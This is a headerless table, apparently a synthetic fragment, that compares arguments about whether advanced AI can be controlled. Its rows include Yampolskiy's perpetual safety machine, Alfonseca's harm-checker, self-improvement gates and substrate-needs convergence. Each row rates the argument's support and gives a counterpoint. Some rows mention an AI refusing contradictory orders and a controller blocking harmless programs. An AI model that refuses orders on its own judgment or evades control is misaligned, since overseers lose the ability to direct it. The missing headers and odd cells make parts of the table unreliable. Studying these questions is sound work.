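| Rudnick's ten steps | Checkable steps | Fixed definitions, independent support, tools | An organisation with machines can limit what no single member could |
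| The order "Disobey!" | Checkable steps, independent support | Things that work, since it also covers people and dogs | The AI may refuse contradictory orders |
| Alfonseca's harm-checker | Checkable steps | Quantifiers, tools | The controller may block harmless programs when unsure |
| Moser's gate for self-improvement | Fixed definitions, steps checked in Lean | Tools, if one reads it as a limit on control | The gate may miss some improvements |
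| Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine | Independent support for the claim that complex software has bugs | Quantifiers, things that work | People accept a small total risk |
| Scrivens's classifier gate | Explicit quantifiers, checkable steps | Tools | The gate may verify changes |
| The hashiness model | Asking how fast the cost of control grows | Checkable steps, since the equations are not public | The controller can notice harm and correct it in time |
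| Substrate-needs convergence | Independent support for selection, where new parts inherit differences | Checkable steps and independent support for the claim that correction must lose | Checks remove lethal variants before they can kill everyone |
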